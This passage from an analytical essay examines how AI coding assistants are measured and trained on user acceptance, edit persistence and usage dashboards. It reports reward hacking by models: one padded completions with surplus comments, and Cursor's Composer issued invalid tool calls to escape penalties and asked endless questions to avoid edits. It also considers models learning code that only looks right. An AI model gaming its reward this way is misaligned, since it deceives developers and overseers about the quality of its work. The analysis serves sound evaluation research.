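This is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. A suggestion with a 40 percent chance of acceptance has an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10 percent chance has an average reward of -0.15, so the model maximizes its reward by showing the first and withholding the second. Earlier systems used a separate filter for this. Copilot had one that Jackson and colleagues believe estimated the chance of acceptance, and it suppressed suggestions scoring below 15 percent. Cursor instead changed the model that writes the suggestions. Because the method requires users' reactions to the current version of the model, Cursor released new versions throughout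 the day and needed 1.5 to 2 hours to collect the data for each training step.

A fixed threshold does not guarantee that suggestions save time. A suggestion saves $p \times s - c$ on average, where $p$ is the chance that it is accepted, $s$ is the time an acceptance saves, and $c$ is the time spent on the suggestion. Showing it therefore saves time only when $p$ is greater than $c/s$, which is 8 percent for a line that takes five seconds to judge and saves a minute, but 50 percent for a block that takes 30 seconds to check and saves the same amount. A flat threshold of 25 percent would hide some useful lines and show some blocks that waste time. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for a suggestion's size and for possible further edits elsewhere in the code, which may reduce this problem.

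Mozannar and colleagues derived a similar threshold but could not apply it, because their best predictive model explained only 13 percent of the variation in how long programmers spent verifying a suggestion.

Cursor's new model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than the old one, and its acceptance rate was 28 percent higher. If both models had the same number of opportunities to make suggestions, the number accepted hardly changed, because 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01. For Ana, this would mean 237 suggestions instead of 300, 91 acceptances instead of 90, and 146 rejections instead of 210. That would be a real improvement for anyone who finds the grey text distracting, but the assistant would contribute about as many accepted suggestions as before.

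In live tests, GitHub compared three 2025 updates to Copilot's next edit suggestions with the existing model. The results show how little can be learned from the acceptance rate alone. The last column is the product of the other two changes, again assuming equal opportunities.

| Update | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Implied accepted suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | −21% | +28% | +1% |
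| Copilot next edit, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| Copilot next edit, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| Copilot next edit, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

The April update had the smallest rise in acceptance rate and by far the largest rise in accepted suggestions. The May update was a response to developers who had complained of too many suggestions, so GitHub may have been happy to give up volume in order to interrupt them less. Other developers asked for the opposite, a model that makes suggestions immediately and continuously, so no single threshold will suit both groups.

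### What the silence costs

A filter also hides some suggestions that the developer would have accepted. Mozannar and colleagues tested theirs on records of about 169,000 past suggestions shown to 535 programmers at Microsoft. At one setting, the filter would have hidden 52.9 percent of the suggestions, and programmers had rejected 91.3 percent of those. For every 1,000 suggestions, programmers accepted 225, and the filter would hide 529, including 46 of the accepted ones. The acceptance rate would rise from 22.5 to 38 percent (179 of 471), but programmers would lose about a fifth of the suggestions they had accepted.

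(The paper gives the new rate as 45.6 percent and calls this a likely overestimate. The formula behind it subtracts the 4.6 percent as a share of accepted suggestions, when it is a share of all suggestions shown.)

A less aggressive setting would have hidden 25.3 percent of suggestions and lost only about 6 percent of the accepted ones. But these figures are calculations from old logs, and no programmer worked with the filter. Mozannar and colleagues say a user study is needed to show whether it makes programmers more productive. They add that Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, applies to acceptance too.

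The people who lose suggestions may also be concentrated in particular groups. TypeScript, JavaScript and Python made up 60 percent of the suggestions Copilot showed in early 2022. If a new model raised acceptance by two points in those languages and lowered it by two points in all others, the overall rate would still rise by 0.4 points. Ziegler and colleagues therefore recommend breaking the figures down by language, editor and region, and not releasing a change that improves the overall rate but makes some of these groups worse off.

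Rejected suggestions can be useful too. A developer who has forgotten the name of a function may see it in the grey text, reject the suggestion because its arguments are wrong, and type the call herself. De Moor, van Deursen and Izadi (2024), in *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion*, tried to allow for this. They trained their filter to treat a developer as wanting help if she accepted a suggestion or if she asked for one with a keyboard shortcut, whether or not she then accepted it. Counting requests makes the filter depend less on the quality of the model behind it, since a developer may ask at a sensible moment and get a bad suggestion. They tried several versions with 34 developers and judged them by a combined score for quality and timing instead of by acceptance alone.

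### From accepted suggestions to retained characters

GitHub's experience supports the 2022 warning. In *The road to better completions*, GitHub explains that it originally optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It added other measures to its targets, including accepted and retained characters.

Counting characters closes the loophole that Ziegler and colleagues described, because cutting a 60-character line into two halves doubles the acceptances but still leaves 60 characters. It creates another loophole by rewarding longer text. If the assistant puts the comment `# Add sales tax to the price and return the total` above Ana's 60-character line, the count rises by 82 percent. She may well leave the comment there, since it does no harm and deleting it takes effort.

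An early version of GitHub's newer model had a similar problem. Reinforcement learning pushed it towards longer completions with too many comments. GitHub calls this "reward hacking", meaning that the model scored well without doing what its makers wanted. GitHub then penalised unnecessary commentary. It describes the training reward in terms of quality, relevance and helpfulness, so the surplus comments can't simply be attributed to the retained-characters measure. But that measure would have counted any comments that developers left in as a success.

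The finished model delivered 20 percent more accepted and retained characters and a 12 percent higher acceptance rate. Its delay was also 35 percent shorter, and a suggestion that arrives sooner is more likely to appear before the developer types past it. These figures therefore don't show how much of the gain came from changing the target.

### Training an agent on its users' reactions

Cursor applied a similar method to a coding agent in 2026. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company trains Composer, the model behind its agent, on what users do after the agent has worked for them. Cursor releases a version, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the model and runs tests to catch anything that has become worse. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day.

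In a live comparison using Composer 1.5, the agent's edits persisted in the codebase 2.28 percent more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13 percent less often, and the delay fell by 10.3 percent. Both behavioural changes are small improvements, but Cursor publishes them without margins of error and does not explain how long an edit must last to count as persisting. Using both signals is still safer than relying on persistence alone, because a user may complain about a bad edit but be too busy to undo it, or may undo it without complaining.

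Composer also found ways to avoid bad rewards. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid tool call, such as a malformed instruction to read a file. Composer learned to avoid the penalty for failure by issuing an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

A subtler problem arose because part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it could not lose reward for code it had not written. This was harder to recognise as a fault because asking is sometimes appropriate. But nothing in the reward discouraged Composer from continuing to ask, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

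Asking questions can distort an agent's persistence rate in the same way that silence distorts measures of inline completion. Suppose an agent receives 60 easy requests, where 90 percent of its edits last, and 40 hard ones, where 40 percent do. If it attempts them all, 70 of its 100 edits last. If it attempts the easy ones and just asks questions about the hard ones, 54 of its 60 edits last. Persistence rises from 70 to 90 percent, but users receive 16 fewer edits that they would have kept. Readers of an agent's persistence rate therefore also need to know how often the agent edited anything, which is the figure that alerted Cursor to the problem.

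### Dashboards and targets at work

Employers can turn the same measures into targets for developers. GitHub gives companies daily and 28-day reports that name each Copilot user and show the number of suggestions they accepted, the lines of code added, the AI credits consumed, and an "adoption phase". A manager could easily rank a team with these figures. The *Adoption Metrics Guide*, written for companies that use Copilot, calls it a common mistake to treat the acceptance rate as a leaderboard and recommends watching its trend instead.

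Climbing such a leaderboard would be easy. Ana could accept every suggestion and delete the ones she didn't want. She could also click the Copy button in the chat panel and paste nothing, since each click counts as an acceptance. Honest work can also produce a gap between the code accepted and the code submitted. Swarmia's *GitHub Copilot activity breakdown*, a help page from a company that sells engineering statistics, notes that an engineer could accept 200 lines from Copilot while creating a ten-line pull request.

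GitHub bases its adoption phases on which AI features a developer uses and how often, not on the acceptance rate. A developer reaches Phase 1 by using inline completion or letting an agent edit files on at least two days out of 28. Developers reach Phase 2 by using one of GitHub's separate agent products, such as its command-line agent or its AI code reviewer, on two days, and Phase 3 by using two or more of them. GitHub counts the AI reviewer even when a developer's company has set it to review every pull request automatically, so a developer can reach Phase 2, "Agent first", without choosing to use an agent.

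GitHub also calculates an "adoption multiplier", which divides the average number of pull requests merged by users in Phases 1 to 3 by the average for everyone below Phase 1. GitHub presents it as the potential lift from becoming a more engaged user. But suppose a company turns on automatic review, and nobody there uses Copilot for anything else. Programmers who merge ten pull requests a month will reach Phase 2, while managers who merge one will stay below Phase 1. The multiplier will be 10, but only because programmers and managers have different jobs. Even without automatic review, people who program all day have more occasions to use Copilot and more pull requests to merge.

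The best-documented case of employees gaming a measure of AI use comes from Amazon and involved tokens. *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools* (Ars Technica, May 2026) reported that some employees had agents carry out unnecessary tasks to increase the number of tokens they consumed. An internal leaderboard called Kirorank scored staff on their activity on the company's AI development platform. Amazon scrapped the leaderboard that month because of concerns about the cost of the extra computing, according to *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The company said the leaderboard had never been a formal or approved tool.

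Amazon has kept some targets. Tilo (2026), in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*, reports a goal for more than 80 percent of its developers to use AI every week. In a memo published in October, Amazon called measures such as token use and code changes "deeply flawed" but said that measures of AI use had correlated well with the results that matter. It told engineers that if AI doesn't help with their work, that is "a finding, not a failing". It also told managers to find out why AI wasn't helping the lightest users and to check whether the heaviest users were delivering correspondingly more.

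Checking heavy use against delivery is sensible, as long as the measure of delivery isn't another count that an agent can inflate. The correlation between AI use and productivity is less reassuring. Amazon's most productive teams may have used a lot of AI when nobody was tracking it, but a past correlation can weaken once people know that managers are looking at the number. Tilo notes that the memo doesn't say whether the figures enter into formal performance reviews, which would greatly affect how hard people try to improve them.

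According to *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026), some companies used to rank staff by how many tokens they consumed, but AT&T, Meta, Uber, Walmart and other firms now cap employees' AI use because of the bills. A cap can also distort behaviour, for instance if a developer saves tokens by not having the agent run the tests again.

The Amazon case shows that some developers will game a measure of AI use when they think their managers care about it. Accepting a suggestion is even easier than setting up a pointless agent, so it is reasonable to expect developers to inflate acceptance rates if those became the target, though none of these reports describes anyone doing so.

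### Code that is right and code that looks right

Training a model on acceptance raises a more serious concern than wasted keystrokes. Developers accept code that looks right to them, so the model might learn to write convincing code instead of correct code. Suppose Ana sees 100 suggestions and accepts whatever looks right. If the toolmaker then trains the model further on acceptance, she might accept more of the next 100 because more of them are correct, or because more of the incorrect ones look right.

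| Out of 100 suggestions | Before training | Result A | Result B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70 | 80 | 70 |
| Wrong, and looks wrong | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong, but looks right | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Accepted | 80 | 90 | 90 |

In result A, the model has turned ten obvious mistakes into correct code. In result B, it has turned them into mistakes that Ana doesn't notice. Her acceptance rate is 90 percent either way, so a reward based on acceptance is the same for both.

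Persistence can distinguish result A from result B, but only if Ana checks the code after accepting it. If she finds and removes half of the hidden mistakes within ten minutes, 85 suggestions last in result A and 80 in result B. If she never looks again, all 90 last in both. The reward is therefore only as good as the users' checking. When users accept a mistake without checking, they let it into their own project and also signal to the toolmaker that it was good code.

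The argument that a model could learn to hide errors rests so far on how the reward works, and the published evidence doesn't settle whether this happens in practice. Mozannar and colleagues found that a model of acceptance can rank fragments above complete solutions, but every option in their test was correct. GitHub's surplus comments and Composer's evasions show that models can learn to exploit gaps in a reward, but neither is a case of a model learning to hide errors.

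There are also reasons to expect something closer to result A. Many mistakes are easy to see, and a model that stops making them will have more suggestions accepted because its code is better. Toolmakers also don't rely on acceptance alone. Before releasing a completion model, GitHub inserts its suggestions into real projects and measures how often the code builds and passes tests, and Cursor runs its own tests on each new version of Composer. These checks limit how far a model can drift towards code that only looks right, but only for faults that the tests cover.

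When training its model for next edit suggestions, GitHub uses a large reasoning model to grade edits on whether they are correct and whether the developer will find the displayed change easy to read. A readable change may help the developer spot a mistake sooner, or it may make them confident enough to press Tab after a glance. These two effects are hard to tell apart in a log.

Cursor is optimistic about learning from real users. Jackson and colleagues argue that people trying to get work done are less forgiving than a benchmark, so each attempt to game the reward is in effect a bug report. That worked for the broken tool calls and the endless questions, which Cursor could detect, but it works less well for faults that nobody notices soon. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but a customer of Ana's shop might not try to spend a voucher twice until the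 following month.

Researchers could directly test whether training on acceptances makes a model's mistakes more convincing. They would train one copy of a model on acceptances and another on whether its code passes tests, then have developers work with both without knowing which was which. They would run a separate set of hidden tests on all the code the developers accepted. The answer would be yes if the copy trained on acceptances had the higher acceptance rate but more of its accepted code failed the hidden tests.

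## Telling skilled acceptance from rubber-stamping

Ana is writing code to total an order in her web shop. She types the first line of a loop, an AI tool suggests the next two, and she presses Tab 0.8 seconds later to accept them. The log is the same whether she had already worked out those two lines and needed only a glance to see that the suggestion matched, or saw only that it looked like a loop and moved on.

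Developers sometimes accept suggestions skilfully and sometimes rubber-stamp them. Barke and colleagues, whose work Mozannar and colleagues summarise, watched programmers use Copilot in "acceleration mode", where the programmer already knows what she wants to write and the assistant helps her write it faster. Studying the suggestion for long would gain her little. But most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a planted command that was plainly dangerous, almost certainly without reading it. To tell the two cases apart, we would need to know what Ana would have done if the two grey lines had been wrong, and a log of her acceptances doesn't include that.

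### Two developers with the same rate

Suppose a share $q$ of the suggestions a developer sees is correct. She accepts correct suggestions with probability $h$ and wrong ones with probability $f$. Her acceptance rate is then

$$r = qh + (1-q)f$$

Suppose 60 percent of suggestions are correct. Ana reads them and accepts 90 percent of the correct ones and 10 percent of the wrong ones. Ben accepts 58 percent of suggestions, whatever they contain.

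| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Correct suggestions accepted ($h$) | 90% | 58% |
| Wrong suggestions accepted ($f$) | 10% | 58% |
| Acceptance rate | 58% | 58% |
| Wrong code accepted, as a share of all suggestions | 4% | 23% |
| Wrong code, as a share of accepted code | 7% | 40% |

Ben lets in almost six times as much wrong code as Ana at exactly the same rate. The trouble is that the rate supplies one equation for two unknowns, $h$ and $f$, even if somebody tells us $q$. If we assume only that nobody prefers wrong code to correct code, a rate of 58 percent is consistent with any $f$ from 0 to 0.58. (In practice we rarely know $q$ either.)

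Better models make this problem worse. In the next table, Ana accepts 99 percent of correct suggestions and still only 10 percent of wrong ones, while Ben accepts everything.

| Share of suggestions that are correct | Ana's rate | Ben's rate | Wrong code accepted, Ana and Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 63.4% | 100% | 4% and 40% |
| 90% | 90.1% | 100% | 1% and 10% |
| 99% | 98.1% | 100% | 0.1% and 1% |

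Ana's rejections show that she reads the suggestions when the model is poor, but a very good model gives her almost nothing to reject, so her acceptance rate approaches Ben's. Real people also type past a few suggestions by accident. If Ben misses 2 percent of them that way, his rate at the bottom of the table is 98.0 percent against Ana's 98.1, and reliably detecting the difference would take about 250,000 suggestions from each of them. Yet out of every 1,000 suggestions, ten of them wrong, Ben still accepts nearly ten mistakes and Ana accepts one.

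A better model does help both by reducing the absolute amount of wrong code. Whether Ben's remaining mistakes matter depends on what they are. One mistake per 100 suggestions is tolerable if it is a typo in a log message, but not if it is a vulnerability in the payment code.

### Sensitivity and threshold

Psychologists faced this problem long ago when they asked people whether they had heard a faint tone. A listener who always says yes never misses a tone, even if her hearing is poor. Signal detection theory separates how well someone can tell two things apart from how ready she is to say yes. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed it as a framework for people who supervise AI. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts accepting correct AI advice as a hit and accepting incorrect advice as a false alarm. This mapping suits code suggestions,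 so the hit rate is $h$ and the false alarm rate is $f$.

The theory assumes that each suggestion gives the developer some overall impression of rightness. Correct suggestions tend to give a stronger impression than wrong ones, but the two overlap, and she accepts whatever exceeds her personal threshold. If both sets of impressions follow bell curves of the same width, two numbers describe her:

$$d' = Z(h) - Z(f) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[Z(h) + Z(f)]$$

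$Z$ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, so $Z(0.5)$ is 0, $Z(0.9)$ is 1.28 and $Z(0.1)$ is −1.28. Sensitivity, $d'$, is the distance between the two curves. The criterion, $c$, is the position of her threshold, and it is negative for someone who accepts readily. In the first table, Ana has a $d'$ of 2.56 and a $c$ of 0. Ben's $d'$ is 0, because he accepts right and wrong code equally often, and his $c$ is −0.20.

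A skilled developer can press Tab quickly because she reaches a high $d'$ in very little time. A developer who rubber-stamps can be just as quick, either because she hasn't read the code and her $d'$ is near zero, or because her threshold is so low that she accepts code she has doubts about. Making suggestions easier to read might raise a low $d'$ but would do little about a low threshold.

The way a tool presents its output can by itself shift the threshold. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a theme was present. Some participants worked alone, some received recommendations from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time, and some received tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. Overall accuracy did not differ clearly between the groups. But people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to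 say that the theme was present, and two of the three recommendation groups lowered their thresholds further during the session. Participants who knew more about the task had better sensitivity but no stricter threshold. The participants were members of the public solving word puzzles, so the result is only suggestive for programmers, though code suggested in grey text at the cursor is also a direct recommendation.

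A low threshold isn't always a fault. Let $B$ be what Ana gains by accepting a correct suggestion instead of rejecting it, and $L$ what she loses by accepting a wrong one. Accepting pays when her impression is more typical of correct code than of wrong code by at least the factor

$$\beta^* = \frac{1-q}{q} \times \frac{L}{B}$$

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) also describes the best threshold as depending on how common signals are and on costs and benefits. On the scale used above, that threshold is $c^* = \ln\beta^* / d'$. The next table applies this formula to Ana, with her sensitivity $d'$ held at 2.56.

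| Share correct | Loss from a wrong acceptance | Correct code she should accept | Wrong code she should accept | Wrong code, as a share of all suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | equal to the gain | 93% | 13% | 5.2% |
| 95% | equal to the gain | 99% | 45% | 2.2% |
| 95% | 20 times the gain | 90% | 10% | 0.5% |

When the model is right 95 percent of the time and mistakes do little harm, Ana's best policy lets through 45 percent of the wrong suggestions. Someone who saw only that figure would call it rubber-stamping. The same policy would be reckless in code where a mistake does 20 times as much harm as a good suggestion does good. So to judge whether she accepts too readily, we need to know the stakes as well as $h$ and $f$.

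People don't follow this formula very closely. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) reviews many experiments in which people moved their thresholds too little when signals became more common or the payoffs changed, a pattern called ["sluggish beta"]. Ana would likewise stay somewhat too suspicious of a tool that has improved, and she wouldn't become strict enough when she moves from a test page to the payment code.

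*Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* cites the same pattern in factory inspection and the reading of dental images, so the pattern isn't limited to laboratory experiments with tones.

Mistakes can also be harder to catch when they are rare. In a visual search experiment in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7 percent of targets when 50 percent of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, searchers look at fewer objects and decide sooner that nothing is there. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, point out that targets appear in well under 1 percent of cases in cancer screening and baggage checks. According to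 *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, radiologists and airport screeners also miss more targets when targets are rare, so training doesn't remove the effect.

If developers miss wrong code more often when it is rarer, as screeners do with knives in suitcases, Ana's $f$ will rise above 10 percent as her assistant improves. She will become harder to tell from Ben partly because she will be reviewing more like him. Reading code differs from searching an X-ray image, so the 30 percent figure shouldn't be applied to code. A change in the same direction still seems likely to me, though, from habit as much as choice, and even among careful people.

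### What would separate them

The most direct evidence is how often a developer accepts wrong code. A toolmaker can measure this by running hidden tests on suggestions afterward or by planting errors. The measurement requires a fair number of wrong suggestions, because a developer whose true rate of accepting them is 30 percent will usually accept between one and five out of ten.

There is also a way to estimate discrimination without knowing which individual suggestions are wrong. Suppose a toolmaker serves two models at random, and tests show that 80 percent of one model's suggestions are correct and 60 percent of the other's. Subtracting one acceptance rate from the other gives

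$$r_1 - r_2 = (q_1 - q_2)(h - f)$$

Ana, whose $h$ is 0.9 and $f$ is 0.1, accepts 74 percent of the better model's suggestions and 58 percent of the worse model's. Ben accepts 58 percent from both. Dividing Ana's 16-point drop by the 20-point difference in quality gives 0.8, which is her $h - f$. This assumes that $h$ and $f$ are the same for both models, which is false if the worse model's mistakes are easier to spot.

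The time a developer spends on suggestions can help distinguish skilled acceptance from rubber-stamping if we compare her times on routine and unfamiliar code. Suppose four in five suggestions are routine, and Ana spends one second on each of those and six on each unfamiliar one. She averages two seconds. Ben has the same average because he spends two seconds on every suggestion, but only Ana slows down when the code gets harder. Comparing each developer with herself also removes differences in reading speed between people. However, this method is limited because a line can be hard for one developer and routine for another.

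Finally, the count has to include what developers do after accepting a suggestion, because some accept first and check afterwards. If a developer accepts every suggestion and then removes nine out of ten mistakes, her $f$ is 1 at the moment of acceptance and 0.1 ten minutes later, and only the later figure describes the code she keeps.

### Planted errors in a programming class

Hutchison and colleagues used Clover, their code completion tool for students, to plant errors in this way. They recruited 56 students from Temple University's second programming course, which teaches Java and normally forbids generative AI, and dropped one whose average viewing time was extreme. After an introduction and a warm-up problem, the students had 60 minutes for the "rainfall problem", a standard exercise in computing education. Clover suggested one line at a time, and nobody told the students beforehand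 that some lines were attention checks. The students received extra credit for taking part, however well they did.

Students accepted an average of 17 suggestions with Tab and left them alone, but the standard deviation was 31, and ten students never did this. On average, students also accepted and immediately edited about 18 suggestions, which Clover counts as rejections, and ignored 36. Twenty-two of the 55 students passed all 26 tests for the exercise.

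Hutchison and colleagues then computed Spearman correlations, which compare students' rank order on two measures.

| Measures compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Tab acceptance rate and failed attention checks | 0.73 |
| Average viewing time and failed attention checks | −0.26 |
| Average viewing time and Tab acceptance rate | −0.47 |
| Number of times the student ran the code and tests passed | 0.26 |
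| Number of runs and average viewing time | −0.47 |
| Failed attention checks and tests passed | −0.17 |
| Tab acceptance rate and tests passed | −0.10 |

Students who pressed Tab more often failed many more checks, a strong correlation (0.73). Those who looked at suggestions for longer failed somewhat fewer, but that correlation (−0.26) is weak and, with 55 students, falls just short of the usual level of statistical significance.

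Part of the 0.73 correlation is there by construction, because students fail a check by accepting a planted suggestion. If every student accepted suggestions at random, some 10 percent of the time and others 80 percent, those who accepted more would fail more checks, and the correlation would be high even though no student was paying more attention than any other. To find out who discriminates, we need to compare each student's acceptance rates for ordinary and planted suggestions. A student who accepts 60 percent of ordinary suggestions and 20 percent of planted ones fails twice as many checks as a classmate who accepts 20 and 10 percent. But the first student is better at telling the two kinds apart, with a $d'$ of 1.1 against the classmate's 0.4, and fails more checks because she accepts suggestions more readily.

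The correlation is still evidence that heavy acceptance in this class was mostly not skilled. If the students who accepted most had done so because they recognised good code at a glance, they should have rejected the planted lines, and the correlation would have been near zero or negative.

Viewing time is harder to interpret. It averaged 12 seconds for a single line, far longer than reading takes, so it must include a lot of time spent thinking about the exercise or being stuck. It also covers ignored suggestions as well as accepted ones. Hutchison and colleagues report a correlation of −0.17 between viewing time and tests passed, but later say that longer viewing went with slightly *better* performance. In either direction, the correlation is too weak to support a conclusion. Students who viewed suggestions for less time ran their code more often, and Hutchison and colleagues suggest that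 some accepted quickly and then ran the code to check it. If so, that checking wouldn't count in the attention checks unless the student fixed the line at once.

None of this shows that pressing Tab makes students inattentive. A student who finds Java difficult may accept more suggestions because she has no better idea, and that difficulty may also make her miss the planted errors. To test for a causal effect, researchers could randomly give half a class a version of Clover that ignores the Tab key for the first three seconds, then see whether that half fails fewer checks.

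It is also unclear how well the result applies to professionals, who can recognise much more code at a glance and have to keep working with the code they accept. In the Microsoft study of 21 programmers, Mozannar and colleagues found an acceptance rate of 30 percent among those with more than six years of professional experience and 38 percent among the rest, but they warn that the groups were too small to draw a conclusion. Brown and colleagues found the reverse at Google, where developers with proven mastery of a language accepted more.

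### Programmers who knew they were judging

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that measured $h$ and $f$ in 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers. Participants saw short functions, each with an AI-written assertion, a line of code that checks whether the function's result is right. They had to say whether the assertion was correct. Half of the assertions were wrong in at least one case.

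The programmers accepted 74 percent of the correct assertions and 51 percent of the wrong ones. Pooled, their answers give a $d'$ of about 0.6, much closer to Ben's than to Ana's. They were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong, at roughly 4 out of 5. Neither general experience nor Python expertise predicted who did better.

The hardest example involved a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. The faulty assertion looks sensible but keeps duplicates from the first list, so it rejects a correct answer whenever a number in both lists appears twice in the first. Only 10 percent of the programmers who saw this assertion noticed the error. Of those who saw the correct version, 92 percent accepted it.

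These people weren't rubber-stamping in any ordinary sense. They knew that judging the code was the whole task, and they spent more than a minute and a half on a typical assertion. The times are revealing:

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Correct assertion | 103 s | 108 s |
| Wrong assertion | 97 s | 123 s |

Catching an error took the longest. But a log of acceptances would contain only the left-hand column, where good decisions took 103 seconds and bad ones 97, which is too close for any cut-off to separate them. The extra time was spent on rejections, which studies of time to accept leave out.

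Kaufman and colleagues also asked ten developers to think aloud while judging five assertions each. In 12 of the 50 judgements, the developer relied at least partly on a feeling that the code looked right or wrong. Of those 12, 7 were mistaken, compared with 4 of the other 38. People may fall back on intuition when a problem is hard, which would explain some of the gap, but the result is still a reason not to assume that a professional's glance is reliable. A fast Tab is most plausibly skilled acceptance when the developer had the code in mind before it appeared, and these participants had no chance to do that. Also, half of the assertions were wrong, a far higher share than most developers would now encounter.

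### Pasting, editing and secure code

Another way to judge whether developers were right to accept code is to check its security. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people, mostly students, five small security-related tasks. Thirty-three could use an assistant built on OpenAI's Codex, and the software logged an acceptance whenever they copied its output into their editor. People with the assistant wrote less secure code on four of the five tasks.

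| Task | Outputs copied, no security experience | Outputs copied, security experience |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting and decrypting text | 22.4% | 9.2% |
| Signing a message | 15.0% | 16.7% |
| Opening files only in a permitted folder | 5.0% | 4.7% |
| Adding a record to a database | 25.3% | 6.7% |
| Formatting a number in C | 0% | 0% |

On the encryption and database tasks, participants with security experience copied far less. In the database task, the assistant often produced working code that would let an attacker insert commands into the query, so copying less was the right response and looks like the lower $f$ that expertise should bring. But the experienced participants may simply have known how to write the query themselves. On the signing task, where assisted participants rarely produced a fully secure answer, experience made no visible difference.

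Perry and colleagues also measured how far each final answer was from the assistant's closest output. Among secure answers, 87 percent involved significant edits. The assistant's output was often insecure, so anyone who ended up with a secure answer would usually have had to change it, and the edits aren't necessarily a sign of care. Someone who ignored the assistant and wrote the answer from scratch would also seem to have edited heavily. Insecure answers ranged from barely edited to heavily edited, so heavy editing didn't guarantee a secure answer.

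A session that produces insecure code can still look good in a log. In one participant's session, the assistant's code for signing messages lacked an import statement. The participant worked out from the error message which library was missing, added it, wrote tests, and submitted the answer once they passed. A log would record an acceptance followed by an edit, several runs and a set of tests, but the tests checked only whether the code worked and so missed that it was insecure.

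Codex was retired long ago, and current models make fewer such mistakes, but results may still depend on the developer's own knowledge. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) observed 15 professional engineers using AI assistants on security-relevant tasks and found that the outcome depended heavily on what the engineer already knew, because the assistants left out security constraints unless someone asked for them.

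### Paying attention and still not understanding

A developer can read every line she accepts and still be unable to explain it the next day. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested understanding directly in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They had 52 developers complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used, and gave a randomly chosen half an AI chat assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without using AI. Anthropic, where the researchers did the work, reports average scores of 50 percent with the assistant and 67 percent without it, with the largest gap on questions about finding errors.

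In the trial, nine people pasted the assistant's code, and nine others retyped it by hand. Those who pasted finished fastest, while those who retyped took about as long as people with no AI. The two groups' quiz scores hardly differed. Retyping makes a developer look at every character, but in this small comparison it took longer without visibly improving understanding.

The questions participants asked seemed to matter more. Four of them had the assistant write everything and averaged 39 percent on the quiz. Two others had it write the code and then asked how it worked, and they averaged 86 percent. Shen and Tamkin note that the two approaches look nearly the same apart from those questions. A record of pastes alone would put all six people in one group. But the groups were small and nobody was assigned to ask questions, so the difference in scores may come from who the participants were.

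Active coding time was also misleading. Within each half of the trial, people who spent longer actively coding scored lower, which Shen and Tamkin attribute to experienced programmers needing less time.

Similar gaps appear when researchers ask participants about code they produced themselves. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a browser game with either an agent that edited their files or a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. The agent's users produced more accurate games but scored much lower on questions about their own code, even though the agent showed them each edit to accept or reject and summarised what it had done. Among the agent's users, those who accepted edits automatically tended to understand less. This supports treating automatic acceptance as a warning sign, though students who understood less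 to begin with may have been more likely to choose it.

*Faster but Not Wiser* (2025) reports that Copilot halved the time people needed for a task in an unfamiliar code base, from about 21 minutes to 11. They understood the code base no better and no worse with Copilot than without it.

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, came closest to measuring what a developer could do if accepted code turned out to be wrong. Their 35 participants, who included students and professional developers, wrote one short Java method themselves and produced another with a chat assistant, without knowing that a comprehension test would follow. The researchers then planted faults in both methods, such as a number off by one or a reversed condition, and asked the participants to find them. On average, participants found 11 percent more of the faults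 in the code they had written themselves and finished 20 percent faster.

That is a modest difference for a single method written within the hour. As expected, it was larger among people who relied heavily on the assistant and engaged little with the task. Only 36 percent of participants said they understood their own code better than the generated code, so asking developers whether they understand what they accepted may not reveal much of the difference.
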